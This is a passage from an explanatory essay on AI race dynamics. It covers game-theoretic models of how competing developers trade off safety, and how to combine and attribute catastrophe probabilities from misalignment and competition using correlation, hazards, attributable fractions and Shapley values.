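In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how a race between the United States and China could raise both risks. It could make war more likely, because automated weapons leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Governments can't measure AI as easily as they can count planes and missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A state could be quicker to attack if it feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. The race could also weaken safety practices and regulation until people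 lost control of AI altogether. The war could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owners. The loss of control would be a mixed scenario if it wouldn't have happened without the race.

### How competing teams choose their precautions

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much safety rival teams would give up to finish first. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

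A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward its rivals. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that n teams choose the same safety level and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains

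ε × s × e / μ.

But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. No team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ / (e × n),

or at s = 1 if that formula gives more than 1. With full enmity and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and it is 80%.

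Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
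| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and greater enmity generally make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, more information does too, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

However, extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

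In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. Any disaster that is a failure of alignment is therefore a mixed scenario by assumption, with both misalignment and competition among its causes. The model explains how a race could create risk, but it can't be used to estimate how much misalignment risk would remain without a race.

### How strong the link is

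*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) leaves some risk even without a race. In its main example, three companies race through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three companies together, that stage would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Gan treats the danger as misalignment, so the 69 percentage points that the race adds are mixed scenarios.

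These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the market's reward for speed to make the companies race at the assumed pace. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

Racing can also undo some of the benefit of safety work. When Gan raised the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% in a model, the companies sped up in response. The risk fell from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% for the same share under a common rule. But slowing down helps in the model only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer. Otherwise, it exposes them to dangerous systems for longer.

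Rivalry doesn't always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high enough, racing is unstable because each firm does better by holding back.

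Fudenberg and Koh also differ from *Racing to the Precipice* in finding that transparency makes restraint easier. In their model, a firm that can hide its progress is more tempted to build a lead before its rival can respond. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions only once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take fewer precautions.

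Governments might hold back for similar reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) gives two countries a choice between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that customers or the fear of costly regulation might also make safety profitable for companies, but warns that fierce competition could distort their calculations.

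Recent evidence is mixed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development to let safety research catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Later that month, six leading AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House. It provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, does not limit the speed of development.

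Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved a participant 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it raised that participant's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

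Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to choose it more often when behind, though this was significant in only some versions of the analysis.

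The experiment suggests that unsafe behavior can spread between rivals. It doesn't show that competition caused the behavior, because every participant had a competitor. Setbacks hurt only the person who took the risk, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would endanger everyone else to win. There are good theoretical reasons to expect a link between racing and danger, but estimates of its strength among real AI companies still rest largely on judgment.

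### What a shared cause does to the total

The next example assumes a strong link between catastrophe from misalignment and catastrophe from competition alone, which needs no misaligned systems. There is a 50% chance of an intense race, which makes both more likely. Once we know whether there is a race, the two are independent.

| | With an intense race | Without one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
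| Misalignment catastrophe | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Purely competitive catastrophe | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| At least one of them | 44% | 6.9% | 25.5% |

Humanity avoids catastrophe only if it avoids both routes. The bottom row therefore comes from

1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 44% with a race, and

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9% without one.

The correct total is the average of 44% and 6.9%, or about 25.5%. An analyst who knew only the overall figures of 17.5% and 11% might add them and get 28.5%. Treating them as independent gives 26.6%, only 1.1 percentage points above the correct total.

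The error is small because the shared cause changes only how often both routes appear in the same future, which is about 3.1% of the time here and would be 1.9% if they were independent. The effect could be larger if nearly all the danger came from a rare kind of race. For example, if an intense race had a 20% probability and accounted for all of the 17.5% and 11% risks, the correct total would be 18.9%.

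Correlation matters much more when a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail together than when either of two routes could lead to it, so an analyst who multiplies the safeguards' failure probabilities needs to be much more careful about shared causes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%. Developers' unwillingness to accept the alignment tax that Carlsmith described could defeat many techniques at once, and a race makes that unwillingness more likely.

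Mislabeled mixed scenarios can also change the total more than correlation does. Suppose that 6 of the 11 points for the "purely competitive" route are really cases like Alder's, which the misalignment estimate already includes. The competitive route then has a probability of 9% with a race and 1% without one, or 5% overall. The correct total falls to

[(1 − 0.70 × 0.91) + (1 − 0.95 × 0.99)] / 2 = 21.1%.

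The label makes a difference of 4.3 percentage points, almost four times the error from ignoring the correlation. If all 11 points were mixed scenarios, the total would be 17.5%. An analyst with limited time should therefore check what each category includes before trying to estimate the correlation.

The shared cause matters most for policy. Preventing the intense race would lower the total from 25.5% to 6.9%, a reduction of 18.6 points. Perfect alignment would leave the 11% from the competitive route, and blocking that route would leave the 17.5% from misalignment. Preventing the race would therefore lower the total more than either, although neither estimate is named after it. Treating the 11% as competition's whole contribution would leave out the 12.5 points that the race adds to the misalignment estimate.

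New evidence about the race should also change both estimates. Suppose an analyst learns that an intense race has begun and raises the misalignment estimate from 17.5% to 30%, but leaves the competitive estimate at 11%. Combining them gives 37.7%, when the total should be 44%.

The 18.6 points are the benefit of preventing the race only if the race itself causes the extra danger. Intense races might happen mostly in worlds where powerful AI is easy to build, which would be dangerous even without a race. Comparing worlds with and without a race would then exaggerate the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests the comparison could instead understate the race's harm. If developers race mainly when the danger is low, the worlds without a race are the ones where racing would have been most dangerous.

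### Which catastrophe comes first

In about 3.1% of the futures in this example, both routes would lead to catastrophe if nothing interrupted them. Whichever comes first pre-empts the other, so only one can. The order affects how much of the total belongs to each category, but not the total itself.

| If both routes would lead to catastrophe | Misalignment comes first in | Competition comes first in | Total |
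|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment is always faster | 17.5% | 8.0% | 25.5% |
| Each is faster half the time | 16.0% | 9.5% | 25.5% |
| Competition is always faster | 14.5% | 11.0% | 25.5% |

The numbers in each row can be added because they are probabilities of what actually happens. The original 17.5% and 11% can't be added because each is the probability that one route would lead to catastrophe if the other never interfered. A statement that competition has "an 11% chance of ending in catastrophe" could mean either kind of probability.

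Another way to allow for pre-emption is to use hazards, the rates at which catastrophes occur among worlds that have survived so far. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe in that year is slightly lower, about 11%, because a world can't be destroyed again in later months. The general formula for a cumulative hazard H is

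P = 1 − e^(−H),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The hazards of separate routes can be added even when their probabilities can't. During a race, the 30% for misalignment corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.357, and the 20% for competition to 0.223. These add up to 0.580, which the formula converts back to the correct 44%. Adding hazards still counts mixed scenarios twice, though, if both rates include them.

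In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10 and the risk from all causes at about 1 in 6. He points out that large risks can combine in surprising ways, but that this hardly matters when every risk is close to zero.

Independent risks of 10% and 20% give a total risk of 28%. Eliminating the 20% risk lowers the total by 18 points, while eliminating the 10% risk lowers it by only 8. The larger risk is twice as likely, but eliminating it lowers the total by more than twice as much. With risks of 10% and 90%, eliminating the larger lowers the total by 81 points and eliminating the smaller lowers it by only 1, because most people saved from the smaller risk would still fall victim to the larger one.

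Ord also suggests a rule for dividing resources when risks are equally easy to reduce, or when nobody knows which is easier. The ideal portfolio then "allocates resources to each risk in proportion to its contribution to total risk", as quoted in *A Critique of The Precipice*. The critique objects that Ord made little effort to find out how easy each risk is to reduce. The rule also assumes that the risks are equally bad. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this assumption as usually reasonable. It is less obviously reasonable for AI, where one estimate may cover extinction and another may include a world where people live comfortably without power.

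Dividing a budget in proportion to the two estimates, 17.5% and 11%, would give 61% of it to misalignment, 39% to the competitive route and nothing specifically to slowing the race, their shared cause, even though that would reduce the risk most. Ord calls conditions like this existential risk factors. His main example is war between great powers, which could make many catastrophes more likely. Grey and Segerie likewise treat race dynamics as an amplifier with no probability of its own to add to the total.

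### Why separate reductions can add up to too much

Credit for reducing a risk can overlap even when the total is correct. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 24% now, and would fall to 6% if people fixed misalignment, 8% if they removed the competitive pressure, and 2% if they did both. Alignment researchers could correctly say that their success would reduce the risk by 18 percentage points, and researchers working on competition could correctly say 16. But doing both would reduce it by only 22 points, not the sum of 34.

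If neither fix creates new dangers and no catastrophe requires both fixes to prevent it, these four figures determine what is in the 24%:

| What would prevent the catastrophe | Share of all futures |
|---|---|
| Either fix alone | 12% |
| Only fixing misalignment | 6% |
| Only removing competitive pressure | 4% |
| Neither fix | 2% |

The 12% consists of mixed scenarios like the two stories that Rohin Shah observed would stop being plausible if either failure were eliminated. Both groups of researchers claim credit for preventing them.

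Epidemiologists describe such reductions with an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear without a given exposure:

(risk now − risk without the exposure) / risk now.

This gives 18/24, or 75%, for misalignment and 16/24, or 67%, for competition. These are the same shares as for smoking and alcohol in Rothman and Greenland's cancer example, because the risks here are twice the rates there. The shares add up to more than 100% for the same reason in both cases.

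An attributable fraction depends on the group it describes. In the earlier example with a 50% chance of an intense race, 84% of the risk in worlds with a race is due to the race, because without it the risk would fall from 44% to 6.9%. Across all worlds the fraction is 73%, because half of them have no intense race. A statement that "most AI risk is due to racing" could refer to either figure.

Separate reductions can also add up to too little. In that example, perfect alignment would remove 14.5 points and blocking the competitive route would remove 8. Doing both would remove all 25.5 points, 3 more than the separate reductions add up to. The extra 3 points come from futures in which both routes are dangerous, so fixing one still leaves people facing the other. Because mixed scenarios make the sum of the separate reductions too large and pre-emption makes it too small, the two errors can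 cancel. A sum that matches the joint reduction therefore doesn't prove that the categories are disjoint.

### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

One way to avoid counting credit twice is to imagine making the fixes one after the other. In the example with a 24% risk, fixing misalignment first lowers the risk from 24% to 6%, and removing competition then lowers it to 2%. That gives misalignment 18 points of credit and competition 4. In the opposite order, competition gets 16 points and misalignment gets 6. Both orders add up to 22, but whichever fix comes first gets the credit for all the mixed scenarios.

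The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average over all possible orders:

- Misalignment: (18 + 6) / 2 = 12 points
- Competition: (16 + 4) / 2 = 10 points

With two causes, this divides the mixed scenarios equally, so misalignment gets its own 6 points plus half of the 12, and competition gets its own 4 plus the other half. The shares always add up to the joint reduction, and a cause that makes no difference gets no credit. Critch, who suggested dividing credit this way, expected most of it to go to progress on cooperation, but in this example competition gets slightly less than half.

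Gan divided the risk in a similar way. In Gan's model, companies race because each wants the commercial prize for finishing ahead and each ignores the harm that a catastrophe would do to the others. Removing only the prize lowers the risk by 63 points, from 75% to 12%. Making each company take full account of the danger its own research creates, while keeping the prize, lowers the risk by 42 points, to 33%. These reductions add up to 105 points, more than the entire risk. Averaging each cause's reduction over the two orders in which the causes can be removed gives 45 points to the prize and 24 to the companies' disregard for one another. These add up to 69 points, the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

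The prize gets 65% of the credit in that calculation, but only 44% when Gan starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. So which force appears to matter more depends on the starting risk, which experts strongly disagree about.

The division also depends on how many causes an analyst names. Suppose someone splits competition into rivalry between companies and rivalry between states, and every catastrophe that needs competition needs both kinds. Each mixed scenario now has three necessary causes, so misalignment gets a third of the 12 points instead of half. Its total falls from 12 to 10, while each kind of rivalry gets 6. Competition now gets 12 points in total and appears more important than misalignment, although the scenarios themselves have not changed.

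Nearly identical Shapley values can also describe very different situations. Suppose the risk is again 24%, but fixing misalignment alone lowers it to 20%, removing competition alone lowers it to 21%, and doing both still lowers it to 2%. The Shapley values are 11.5 and 10.5, almost the same as before. But either fix alone would remove at least two-thirds of the risk in the original example and at most a sixth in this one, so funding only one of them here would achieve little.

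A Shapley value also doesn't account for a project's chance of success. Suppose that, in the original example, an alignment program has a 50% chance of fixing misalignment, and a diplomatic program with the same budget has a 10% chance of removing the competitive pressure. Their Shapley values are 12 and 10, but funding the alignment program alone would lower the risk by an average of 9 points, and funding the diplomatic program alone would lower it by 1.6. If someone else had already fixed misalignment, the diplomatic program would lower the risk by an average of only 0.4 points. A funder therefore needs to know the risk with and without each fix, each program's chance of success, and what others are already doing.
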